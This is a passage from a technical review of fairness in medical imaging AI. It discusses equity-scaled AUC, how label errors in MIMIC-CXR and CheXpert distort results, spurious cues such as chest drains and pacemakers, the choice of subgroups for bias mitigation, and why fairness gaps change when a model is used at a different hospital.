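Zhang and colleagues also point out that training a model for equalised odds distorts its predicted risks, which matters clinically because guidelines often recommend treatment above a certain risk. A doctor who applies such a cut-off to the model's predictions in effect treats the groups at different levels of true risk.

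### When the best possible model has a gap

No training method could remove the gaps in the shadow example, because the scan contains no further information. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They ask which fairness criteria a model is certain to meet if it predicts each patient's risk as accurately as its inputs allow. The answer depends on how the groups differ and on whether the model is given each patient's group.

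| What differs between the groups | Model knows the group | Calibrated in each group | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of patients, as in the example | Yes or no | Yes | Not in general |
| Only how common the disease is | No | Not in general | Yes |
| Only how common the disease is | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| The risk of patients with the same features | No | Not in general | Not in general |
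| The risk of patients with the same features | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| How the disease shows itself | No | Not in general | Not in general |
| How the disease shows itself | Yes | Yes | Not in general |

Equal error rates are guaranteed in only one of these cases, and only because the model has no information about group membership, which makes it less well calibrated. The presence or absence of a gap in error rates is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is good.

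Withholding the attribute makes little difference if the input reveals it. Networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, and Pfohl and colleagues show that a model with such inputs behaves as if group membership were one of them. This fits Bernhardt and colleagues' argument that unequal disease rates alone can produce the X-ray result. "No finding" is more common among Black patients than white patients in MIMIC-CXR, so a network calibrated for both groups would predict "no finding" more often for Black patients, whether healthy or sick. This explanation assumes that the labels are correct and that the difference in disease rates is real.

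Pfohl and colleagues suggest a controlled comparison to find the source of a gap. In the example, a researcher would reweight all 2,000 patients so that 20% had a shadow, as in group B. The true positive rate in the reweighted population is 50%, the same as in group B, so the mix of patients explains the whole gap. On US census data, differences in features between racial and ethnic groups explained more of the gaps in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance. A poor model can also pass this check, because it may be equally bad for similar patients in every group, so the check complements the raw subgroup results but can't replace them.

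Gupta and colleagues resample their test set with a similar aim, to account for differences in subgroup size and disease prevalence. Matching prevalence matters for accuracy and the reliability of a positive result, but by itself it should not change an AUC, which compares sick patients with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each.

Demographic parity is the hardest criterion to defend when disease rates really differ between groups. In MIMIC-CXR, "no finding" applies to 63% of the images from patients aged 18 to 40 and 23% of those from patients over 80. A model that reproduced every label would score 0.59 on demographic parity, while a model that gave every patient the same answer would score 1. Jin and colleagues treat the criterion as optional because disease rates can differ, as with glaucoma, which is not equally common in men and women.

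Recorded rates sometimes differ between groups only because one group gets less care. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, distinguishes demographic parity from need-based fairness, in which predictions follow the actual burden of disease instead of the use of care. When labels record use of care, demographic parity would equalise the share of patients flagged in each group but would not identify who is sick, so a better label would help more.

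### Equity-scaled AUC

Some benchmarks combine performance and fairness in one number. Jin and colleagues define:

equity-scaled AUC = overall AUC / (1 + standard deviation of the subgroup AUCs)

With two subgroups, the standard deviation is half the gap. The LoRA model had an overall AUC of 0.825 and a gap of 0.0195 between men and women, so its score is 0.825 / 1.0098 = 0.817. A gap of almost two points therefore lowers the score by less than one point. Adding LAFTR, the adversarial method, cut the gap by two thirds but lowered the AUC by two points, so the score fell to 0.803.

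In practice, the score mostly follows overall AUC. Applying the formula to the average results on HAM10000 gives 0.869 for RandAugment and 0.866 for ERM, although RandAugment has the wider gap. Very different models can also have nearly the same score. A model with an overall AUC of 0.86 and subgroup AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 scores 0.819, and one with an AUC of 0.82 overall and in both subgroups scores 0.820. The second model is 8 points worse for one group and 2 points better for the other.

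A standard deviation can also hide poor performance in one group when there are many groups. If nine groups have an AUC of 0.88 and a tenth has 0.73, the standard deviation is 0.045, the same as for two groups whose AUCs differ by only 0.09.

The ranking can even depend on the units. In Bhosale and colleagues' study of report-writing models, which measured scores and gaps in points out of 100, FairLLaVA fell behind the weaker Qwen2.5 after scores were scaled by the race gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same results would give FairLLaVA 0.343 / 1.100 = 0.31 and Qwen2.5 0.16, reversing the order.

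Equity-scaled AUC remains in use. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) calculates it for different ways of dividing cases between a model and clinicians, then summarises the results as the area under a curve. A reader cannot recover any subgroup's AUC from that number.

*RISED* recommends reporting several metrics with confidence intervals instead. But a developer with five rankings to choose from can often find one that favours a new method. Researchers can guard against this by naming the main metric before they see the results. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) base the choice of metric on the intended clinical use and the kind of disparity, and focus on calibration for their work on risk prediction.

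### Wrong labels in the test data

All these metrics except demographic parity compare predictions with labels, and the labels may be wrong. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, a program called the CheXpert labeller assigns most labels by applying rules to the text of radiologists' reports. A radiologist on Zhang and colleagues' team read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the program had marked "no finding", about 200 for each sex in each of three racial groups. Judging from the text alone, the radiologist agreed with the label in 64.1% of cases.

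Label accuracy differed by age. It was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80, so poor labels may partly explain the networks' lower AUC in older patients. Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, race or combinations of the two.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Assume that a model ranks younger and older patients equally well, that the wrong "no finding" labels fall on sick patients at random, and that all the other labels are right. When a truly sick patient carries a "no finding" label, comparing that patient with another sick patient is a coin toss, so:

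measured AUC = (1 − share of wrong labels) · true AUC + share of wrong labels · 0.5

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "no finding" labels | 20% | 50% |
| True AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Measured AUC | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The model appears to have a gap of 0.12 when it has none. Label errors also affect the comparison of methods. If a method raised the true AUC for older patients by 0.04, the benchmark would measure a gain of only 0.02, which is harder to distinguish from noise. A ranking by worst-group AUC would then depend on the group with the least reliable labels. The real effect is probably smaller than in the example, because the program is more likely to overlook minor findings than obvious ones. A good model would also give patients with minor findings scores close to those of healthy patients.

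The audit covered only reports marked "no finding", so it cannot measure how often the program wrongly recorded a disease. Older patients often have several conditions, which makes their reports harder to classify for a radiologist as well as for the program. The reports themselves may also be wrong about what the X-ray shows.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the network's predictions with outcomes that don't depend on anyone's reading of a report, such as whether the patient died in hospital. They used 42,877 X-rays taken during hospital stays. Calibration did not differ significantly between groups when measured against the "no finding" labels, but it did when measured against deaths. Among patients with the same predicted chance of "no finding", those whose race was neither Black nor white died more often. Length of stay also varied with age at the same predicted chance, but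 this may only be because hospitals care for older patients differently.

Biased labels can do further damage when developers use them to set the cut-off. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) studied this with mammograms, changing 30% of the breast-density labels in one direction within one subgroup. A cut-off chosen with those labels could substantially affect results for one or all subgroups when the mislabelled subgroup was a large majority or when the images did not reveal a patient's subgroup.

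Expert labels are expensive, but an audit can estimate fairness gaps more precisely by combining a small number of them with unlabelled data. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) tested a published network for detecting enlarged hearts on CheXpert, using 500 images labelled by radiologists and 64,740 unlabelled ones. The unlabelled images reduced the variance of the estimated gap in true positive rate between men and women by 61%, about as much as labelling 780 more images would have. With this added precision, the audit found signs of a gap in the true positive rate, but the false positive rates were consistent with equality.

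## How the cause of bias and the choice of subgroups decide what works

Wrong labels are one of several reasons a model may work less well for one group of patients. The group may also be small, its disease rate may differ, the network may rely on a misleading clue, or the disease may look different or be harder to see in that group. Two hospitals can therefore measure the same gap but need different remedies because the causes differ.

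Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, use a causal model to separate the causes that lie in the data. They divide an image into features that the disease produces, such as a shadow on the lung, and features that reveal the patient's group, such as skin colour. A dataset is unbiased, in their sense, if the group features add nothing to the prediction:

P(label | disease features, group features) = P(label | disease features)

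A dataset can break this rule because the disease is more common in one group (a prevalence disparity), because it looks different between groups (a presentation disparity), or because similar patients from different groups receive different labels (an annotation disparity).

Such a difference can be fair. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so a model that analyzes brain scans should use signs of age. But if some racial groups have worse access to skin clinics, a dataset from those clinics may misstate how common skin cancer is in each group, and a model should not reproduce that error. The data can look the same in both situations, so no algorithm can determine from the data which difference to keep. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference would still exist in an unbiased clinic that used the model.

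| Cause of the gap | Example | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Few images of cancer on dark skin | More patients from every group in equal numbers; resampling |
| Disease rates that really differ | Alzheimer's disease and age | Ordinary training, perhaps with the attribute as an input |
| Disease rates distorted by data collection | Unequal access to a skin clinic | Resampling, or more data |
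| Wrong labels | Software that reads English reports better than Spanish ones | Relabelling everyone by the same rules |
| A misleading clue | A scanner mark that is more common among sick patients | Balancing the clue against the diagnosis |
| Disease that looks different | Patients whom doctors refer at a later stage | Better data; ordinary training if the difference is biological |
| Disease that is harder to diagnose | Older patients with several diseases | More data from that group, or a better measurement |

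A model may perform worse on a group because the group is small or because its diagnosis is harder to learn. Both problems call for more data, but from different patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a tool for telling the two apart. It trains a small network to compress and reconstruct the data from each group, then uses the learning curve to estimate how many examples each group needs. If the combined data are about as easy to learn as the well-represented group's data, collecting equal numbers from each group should be enough. If the combined data are harder to learn, the under-served group is more varied, and all the new data should come from that group. On chest X-rays, collecting data this way reduced AUC gaps by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding.

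AEquity can also detect a bad label. Models that predict health care costs underestimate how much care Black patients need, even when they predict the costs equally well for Black and white patients. A fairness method that equalises accuracy would not correct this. In a sample of 1,024 patients, AEquity found a significant difference between Black and white patients with high total costs, but none between those with many chronic conditions, so the number of chronic conditions is the better label.

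### How averaging can hide a method that works

Like MEDFAIR, NH-Fair does not separate these causes because, as Tan and colleagues note, one dataset often has several.

Suppose a benchmark has 18 comparisons, and each of three causes explains the gap in six of them. Each of three methods matches a different cause, raising worst-group AUC by 0.030 when that cause is present and lowering it by 0.015 otherwise. Every method averages zero gain over ERM and beats it in only six comparisons. The benchmark results would suggest that no method works, although a developer who knew the cause could gain 0.030 every time by choosing the matching method.

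This could explain the results of MEDFAIR and NH-Fair, but the results could also be explained by the methods not working for any cause of bias. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need either a proof about a particular method or data in which they know the cause of the bias.

### Why removing the attribute rarely helps

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that adversarial training and disentanglement cannot improve predictions by removing the patient's group from the representation when the test patients come from the same source as the training patients. The argument has three steps:

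1. With enough data, ordinary training uses group features only if they help to predict the label. A method has something to remove only if the training data are biased in the sense defined above.
2. Removing the group features does no harm only if they would not have helped to predict the labels of the test patients. The test data must therefore be unbiased.
3. Training and test data from the same source cannot be biased and unbiased at once.

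The method therefore removes either no information or useful information. Most benchmarks split one dataset at random into training and test patients, so the theory predicts the poor results that adversarial methods get in them. The proof covers only the quality of predictions, so these methods can still equalise the share of patients flagged in each group.

The first step assumes plenty of data. A network trained on few images may learn group features that don't help prediction, and removing them could then help in the same way as regularisation. Jones and colleagues doubt that this effect matters for large networks and large datasets, but five of MEDFAIR's ten datasets have fewer than 600 images or scans.

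### Experiments with a known cause

The same researchers then tested what happens when the test data do not share the training data's bias. They took five medical image datasets, with 11 pairings of dataset and attribute, and made three damaged versions of each pairing by blurring the images of half the sick patients in one group, removing half of those patients, or relabelling half of them as healthy. They trained ERM and two representation methods five times each on the original and on every damaged version, for 660 runs in total, and tested every model on undamaged data.

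With the original training data, the adversarial method was never clearly more accurate than ERM for either group, as expected from the proof. With damaged data, it helped only when the damage was blurring and the network could easily identify the patient's group. It gave little benefit when sick patients were missing, although *No Fair Lunch* had suggested a year earlier that such methods might suit this case.

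How easily a network can identify the group is called subgroup separability. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, measure it as the AUC of a network trained to predict the attribute:

| Attribute and image | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sex, retina photographs (PAPILA) | 0.642 |
| Sex, skin images (HAM10000) | 0.723 |
| Age, skin images (HAM10000) | 0.803 |
| Skin type, skin photographs (Fitzpatrick17k) | 0.891 |
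| Race, chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.951 |
| Sex, chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.986 |

Separability matters because a network's prediction is a weighted average:

predicted risk = Σ over groups of (risk for this image in the group) · (probability that the patient belongs to the group)

Suppose 80% of patients with a certain shadow on their scans have a disease, but a quarter of the sick patients in group B are labelled healthy. Among patients with the shadow, the labels then show disease in 80% of group A and 60% of group B. A network that can recognise a patient's group learns both rates and underestimates the risk in group B. If it cannot recognise the group, and group B makes up a fifth of the patients with the shadow, it predicts 76% for all of them, which is close to the true 80%.

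In an experiment by Jones and Glocker, mislabelling a quarter of the sick patients in one group caused no significant loss of accuracy in any pairing with a separability below 0.9. Above that level, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as separability rose. Label errors could therefore appear harmless in a benchmark of retina photographs but serious in one of chest X-rays.

Synthetic images allow tighter control. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) generated brain MRI scans with known disease effects and sources of bias. Of the three mitigation methods they compared, reweighting was the most successful in their set-up.

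This control makes the experiments less realistic. Blurring an image is a crude substitute for a real difference in how a disease looks, and a real dataset may have several biases that nobody has identified. The 660 runs also rely on the original datasets being unbiased, which they probably are not. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that planted bias is unlikely to capture the complexity of real bias. A realistic test would need biased training data and unbiased test data, but a hospital with unbiased data could train on that instead.

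### A gap between the sexes and its link to chest drains

Chest X-ray networks often detect a disease better in one sex than in the other. The likely explanations seemed to be that the training data contained too few women or that breast tissue obscured the lungs. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested both explanations on CheXpert and the NIH collection. Some patients had more than a hundred X-rays, so the researchers kept one per patient. They trained networks on data with no women, half women or only women, and repeated this on ten random splits of the data.

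For pneumothorax, the AUC in the NIH data was higher for men even when the network had trained only on women, while in CheXpert it was higher for women. Cropping out the lower two fifths of every image to remove the breasts slightly reduced performance but did not close the gap between men and women. Networks trained on either dataset had a large gap only when tested on NIH patients. A biological cause should have produced a similar gap in both datasets, so Weng and colleagues concluded that some unknown feature of the datasets was responsible.

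Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, identified a likely cause of the bias. They sorted X-rays into clusters that the network represented in similar ways, then looked for differences between the clusters with the largest and smallest errors. This pointed to chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat pneumothorax. A drain suggests that a doctor has already found the disease. In both collections and both sexes, the network predicted a higher risk of pneumothorax for patients with a drain, whether or not they had the disease.

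| Share of patients with a drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures could explain why the gap changes direction. In the NIH data, drains identify a larger share of cases in men than in women. In CheXpert, they identify the same share in both sexes but cause more false alarms among men. A network that relied only on drains would have an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women in CheXpert.

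Olesen and colleagues tested the idea by changing the mix of drains in the CheXpert test set. The AUC differed significantly between the sexes with the natural mix (p < 0.001), but not when drains were equally common in men and women (p > 0.1). A smaller gap may remain, and the patients' other diseases may also have contributed. The researchers could not repeat the test on the NIH data, where the gap was larger, because they had no drain labels for patients without pneumothorax.

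For atelectasis, the researchers suspect that ECG wires cause the bias. Among patients without the disease, 95% of the X-rays they checked in the worst-predicted cluster showed these wires, compared with 10% in the best-predicted one. They checked only 100 images per cluster and did not test whether balancing how often wires appear would close the gap in prediction between the clusters, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

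Resampling by sex could not have removed a gap caused by chest drains, because drains would still be linked to pneumothorax in both men and women. A developer would have to balance the data so that drains are equally common in images with and without pneumothorax, which requires someone to label the drains.

### Choosing subgroups by the cause

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this case experimentally. They trained 306 models on chest X-rays, celebrity faces, handwritten digits and online comments. They used GroupDRO, resampling, separate classifiers and CFair, which makes the groups' representations similar within each diagnosis. They tried 15 ways of defining the subgroups for GroupDRO and resampling, and 12 for the other two methods.

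The X-ray task used 3,225 images from CheXpert. The network had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading clue was a pacemaker. The researchers chose the images so that the clue matched the diagnosis in 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. For 1,000 patients of each sex, that gives:

| | One sex | The other sex | Test set, either sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid and a pacemaker | 475 | 400 | 250 |
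| Fluid, no pacemaker | 25 | 100 | 250 |
| No fluid, but a pacemaker | 25 | 100 | 250 |
| Neither | 475 | 400 | 250 |

A network that relied only on pacemakers would be right for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other in the training data, but for only half of each sex in the test set. ERM's accuracy fell from 89.8% on validation data, which had the same link as the training data, to 65.9% on the test set. On the validation data, the gap between the sexes was 11.6 points, twice the gap between patients with and without a pacemaker. A developer who saw these figures would probably apply a fairness method to sex.

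The table averages the results for GroupDRO and resampling over all four datasets. Attributes in the other datasets go by the names of the matching X-ray attributes. The accuracies and gaps compare the sexes on test data, and the last column is explained below.

| Subgroups used in training | Accuracy, worse-served sex | Gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points | 0.527 |
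| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points | 0.527 |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points | 0.527 |
| Sex and diagnosis | 69.9% | 7.4 points | 0.527 |
| Pacemaker | 69.6% | 7.4 points | 0.527 |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points | 0.113 |
| Sex, pacemaker and diagnosis | 79.2% | 2.0 points | 0 |

Grouping patients by pacemaker status and diagnosis halved the gap between the sexes, while grouping them by sex did not reduce it. Alloula and colleagues report that grouping by sex, or its equivalent, did worse than no mitigation in 10 of 16 combinations of method and dataset. The average loss in the table is about one point, less than the usual variation between runs, but CFair's AUC fell by up to 0.14 on the digits.

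Separate classifiers need both sick and healthy patients in every subgroup, so the useful grouping for them is by pacemaker alone. This grouping raised AUC by 0.07 on the X-rays.

The pattern did not extend to JTT, which uses subgroups only to choose among trained models. On the X-rays, ERM had an AUC of 0.740. Choosing JTT's model by pacemaker and diagnosis gave 0.791, but so did choosing it by sex, and choosing it by all three attributes gave 0.682.

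### How close reweighting can get to balanced data

Alloula and colleagues explain the main results by asking how closely reweighted training data can resemble the test data. Sex, pacemaker and diagnosis form eight combinations. Each makes up 1/8 of the test data and a share *p* of the reweighted training data. The distance between the two is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

distance = Σ (1/8) · ln[(1/8) / p]

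The paper writes the divergence in the opposite direction, but its published values match this version. The divergence is zero when all eight shares are equal, and it starts at 0.527. The training data already have equal numbers of men and women, so resampling by sex changes nothing. Reweighting by pacemaker and diagnosis removes the link between them and cuts the divergence to 0.113. The remaining divergence is due to the patients whose pacemaker status and diagnosis don't follow that link, 80% of whom are still of one sex. Using sex, pacemaker and diagnosis together reduces the divergence to zero.

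Groupings with a shorter distance tended to have a higher test AUC, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in magnitude. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the groupings have a distance close to either 0.113 or 0.527. The correlations therefore mainly show that the groupings near 0.113 did better than those near 0.527.

The theory behind the measure also gives only a loose upper limit on test error, equal to training error plus √(distance / 2). At a distance of 0.527, a network with no training errors could be wrong 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. To calculate the distance, a developer has to know the misleading clue and how common each combination will be among future patients. The theory covers only misleading correlations, so it gives no guidance on wrong labels or on a disease that looks different in one group.

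Splitting the subgroups more finely made no significant difference, so including an irrelevant attribute may do little harm if each subgroup still has enough patients. GroupDRO and resampling still outperformed ERM, though by a smaller margin, when more than 10% of the pacemaker-and-diagnosis annotations were wrong. A hospital that suspects a model relies on a clue such as a pacemaker could therefore start with rough labels.

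### How the choice of datasets shapes the conclusion

The type of bias in the test datasets can determine whether fairness methods seem to work. The table shows how many methods in NH-Fair did better than ERM in the worst-served group. Gains are in points of accuracy for the first three datasets and hundredths of AUC for the two medical ones.

| Dataset | Methods that beat ERM | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
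| Waterbirds | 10 of 13 | 5.3 |
| CelebA (faces) | 2 of 13 | 0.1 |
| FairFace (faces) | 2 of 12 | 1.4 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 3 of 13 | 1.8 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | 12 of 13 | 2.1 |

Tan and colleagues suspect that backgrounds are easier to correct for than differences between people, but that would not explain the gains on Fitzpatrick17k. The design of the test set may also explain the gains on Waterbirds. The two backgrounds are equally common in the test images but not in the training images, so a network that ignores the background has an advantage. When researchers split a dataset of patients at random, any misleading link in the training data also helps on the test data. Even on Waterbirds, the adversarial method LAFTR did no better than ERM in the worst-served group.

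Medical datasets also come from a narrow range of sources. Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, examined 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023, with 458 tasks, to see whether the data represent clinical practice. Researchers often reuse these data as benchmarks. The study did not measure performance gaps between patients. About 70% of tasks used data from the United States, compared with 1.3% for South America and 1.0% for Africa. The median task used data from a single medical centre.

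MRI was the most common type of image, used in 35% of the competition tasks, more than four times its share of imaging in US health care. Ultrasound's share of the tasks was about a sixth of its share of US imaging. MEDFAIR has no ultrasound dataset, so it cannot be used to test one of the examples in *No Fair Lunch*, in which clinics refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease. Only 26% of the competition tasks included any information about patients' ages, so most of them are hard to reuse for studying gaps between age groups.

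## Whether fairness carries over to other hospitals

Benchmarks usually test a model on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, but many hospitals will use models trained on other hospitals' patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects fairness. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, and tested them on Boston patients and on five other X-ray collections: three American (CheXpert, NIH and SIIM), one Spanish (PadChest) and one Vietnamese (VinDr).

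The networks cover every combination of four tasks, four attributes, six methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The tasks were to recognise "no finding", fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race together. The methods were ERM, resampling, GroupDRO, a moving average of the network's weights, and two adversarial methods, DANN and CDANN. DANN is meant to remove information about the attribute from the representation altogether, while CDANN is meant to remove it among patients with the same label.

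Yang and colleagues measured fairness as the difference in how often disease was missed in two subgroups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

### Fairness at the training hospital

On Boston patients, ERM's miss rates for cardiomegaly differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups. GroupDRO and DANN produced models that closed this gap at a similar AUC. The result also held for worst-group AUC, and for other diseases and attributes. On a set of retina photographs, ERM's miss rates differed by 43 points between two age groups, and several methods again narrowed the gap with little loss of AUC. On skin images the gaps were below 2 points, so ERM needed little correction.

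The fairer models were worse in other ways. For "no finding", models with a smaller gap in missed disease tended to have a larger gap in calibration error. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. Some conflict between the two is unavoidable when disease rates differ between groups. The fairer models also scored lower on average precision and F1, which both fall when more positive predictions are wrong.

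### Why MEDFAIR reached a different verdict

Zong and colleagues found no method significantly better than ERM. Yang and colleagues' result does not contradict this, because the two teams investigated different questions.

| | MEDFAIR | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness measure | AUC gap and worst-group AUC | Gap in missed disease at a cut-off |
| Models compared | One selected model per method | All trained models, on a Pareto front |
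| Training data | Ten datasets of several kinds | Mainly one X-ray collection |
| Evidence of success | A better average rank across datasets | A smaller gap at a similar AUC |

The choice of fairness measure matters most, because a method can close a gap in error rates without changing any group's AUC. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that record race and found no significant racial difference in AUC in any model at either hospital. False positive rates, however, differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital, with a median difference of 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, with a median of 6. A mitigation method that targets race would therefore have a lot of room for improvement by Yang and colleagues' measure but almost none by MEDFAIR's.

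The Pareto front also favours the mitigation methods, because each method contributed 36 models to each combination of task and attribute, and one fair and accurate model among them can put the method on the front. MEDFAIR's selection rules all used AUC, so they could easily have missed that model. A hospital would still have to identify it from validation data.

A method can work well on Boston X-rays without ranking highly across ten datasets. Yang and colleagues also tested on one retina dataset and one skin dataset, but these are too few to support a general claim about medical imaging.

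### Accuracy carried over but fairness often did not

The researchers then tested the Boston models on the other collections. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, they calculated how closely results in Boston matched results elsewhere. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, in every combination. The correlations for the fairness gap were much less consistent:

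| Correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 8 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| Negative | 5 |

For fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, the correlation between a model's fairness in Boston and its fairness at other hospitals was 0.98, so a developer could have chosen the fairest model for those hospitals from Boston data alone. For pneumothorax, with sex and race as the attribute, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The best trade-offs did not reliably carry over either. For cardiomegaly and race, models on the Boston Pareto front often did worse than other models on the new data.

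One weakness is that the main external test pooled the five collections. Pneumothorax appears in 28.4% of the SIIM images but only 0.3% of the PadChest images. If the mix of patients also differs, a gap between groups in the pooled data may partly reflect differences between hospitals. The results for race avoid this problem because CheXpert is the only external collection that records race, but they therefore depend on a single hospital.

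### Splitting the new gap into parts

Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new hospital into the old gap and the change in each group. If E(g, hospital) is the error rate in group *g*, then:

E(A, new) − E(B, new) = [E(A, old) − E(B, old)] + [E(A, new) − E(A, old)] − [E(B, new) − E(B, old)]

They applied this to an ERM model that learned to recognise "no finding" from Stanford's CheXpert and then moved to Boston. At Stanford, the rate at which the model wrongly cleared sick patients was 0.1 points lower for women than for men, which was not a significant difference. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men:

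new gap = −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0 points

The paper gives the new gap as 3.2 points, a discrepancy that rounding can barely explain. Either way, almost all of the gap comes from the larger increase among women. If the rate had risen by 3.9 points for both sexes, the gap would have stayed at −0.1, although the model would have been worse for everyone.

The formula holds for any model, so it shows where the change occurs but not why. The preprint of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), links the increase to a shift in the operating point, the place on each group's ROC curve where the cut-off falls. "No finding" applies to 10% of the Stanford images but 40% of the Boston ones.

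An earlier experiment suggests that such a gap may depend more on the patients than on where the model was developed. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained one network on each collection and tested both networks on both collections. They set each cut-off so that the overall rate of wrongly cleared patients was 20%. The table shows this rate by group.

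| Training data | Test data | White | Black | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Stanford | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Boston | Stanford | 20% | 23% | 21% | 19% |
| Boston | Boston | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Stanford | Boston | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |

The Stanford network had no gap between the sexes at Stanford and a 2-point gap in Boston, much like the model in Yang and colleagues' example. But the network trained on Boston patients had the same gap there, so training on local data would not have prevented it.

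Glocker and colleagues then resampled the Boston test set so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. The gap shrank from 6 points to 1, with rates of 20% for white patients and 21% for Black patients, so most of it came from the mix of patients. That mix doesn't explain every gap, because when Yang and colleagues balanced their test set by age, race and disease rate, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained.

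### Why the new hospital changes the gap

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out when fairness is certain to carry over. For equalised odds, the condition is:

P(inputs | diagnosis, group, new hospital) = P(inputs | diagnosis, group, old hospital)

For the gap between groups to carry over, the model must receive similar data at both hospitals for patients of the same group and diagnosis. At a fixed cut-off, a larger share of older or sick patients at the new hospital does not change the gap. The gap can change if the new hospital's patients are at a different stage of disease or its scanner produces different images.

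Suppose a model detects 90% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones. At the first hospital, 80% of the sick patients of both sexes have severe disease, so the true positive rate is 80% for both. At the second hospital, doctors refer women earlier, so only half of the sick women have severe disease. The rate for women falls to 65% while the rate for men stays at 80%. This 15-point gap appears even though the model is the same and still detects equally severe cases at the same rate in women and men.

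Schrouff and colleagues test what has changed between two hospitals by comparing the patients' demographics, then the diagnoses among similar patients, then the images or records among similar patients with the same diagnosis. At each step they reweight the data so that differences found earlier do not distort the comparison. The test needs some labelled data from the new hospital, and with a small sample it can miss a real change.

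They first applied it to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The model learned from 12,024 American cases, and its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 points between age groups on other American patients. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap between age groups was 12.86 points. Everything they tested had changed: the Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common among people of the same age and sex, and the images differed even for the same condition. For one common type of growth in women over 65, for example, the typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

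Their second example is a more direct warning about bias mitigation. They trained a model on records from general intensive-care units to predict which patients would stay longer than three days, then tested it in the cardiac units of the same Boston hospital. They also adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across age groups, using only data from the general units.

| Largest accuracy gap between age groups | General units | Cardiac units |
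|---|---|---|
| Original model | About 7 points | About 7 points |
| After adjustment | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |

The original gaps were about the same size but affected different patients. People aged 45 to 64 were among the worse served in the general units but among the better served in the cardiac units. An adjustment that favoured them would help in the general units but could widen the gap in the cardiac units.

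Some methods are meant to keep a model fair at new hospitals by using only features whose relationships stay the same across hospitals. In the intensive-care example, so much had changed that no usable features would remain. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data early from the places that will use a model, and first running it there without letting it affect care. Yang and colleagues also recommend continuing to monitor each subgroup. They note that, when they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require medical AI to be tested on outside data.

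### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

If the smallest gap at the training hospital is an unreliable guide, developers need another way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that use only data from the training hospital. They first discarded models whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ERM model. Then, for each of 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute, they compared the gap of the model each rule chose with the smallest gap among the candidates.

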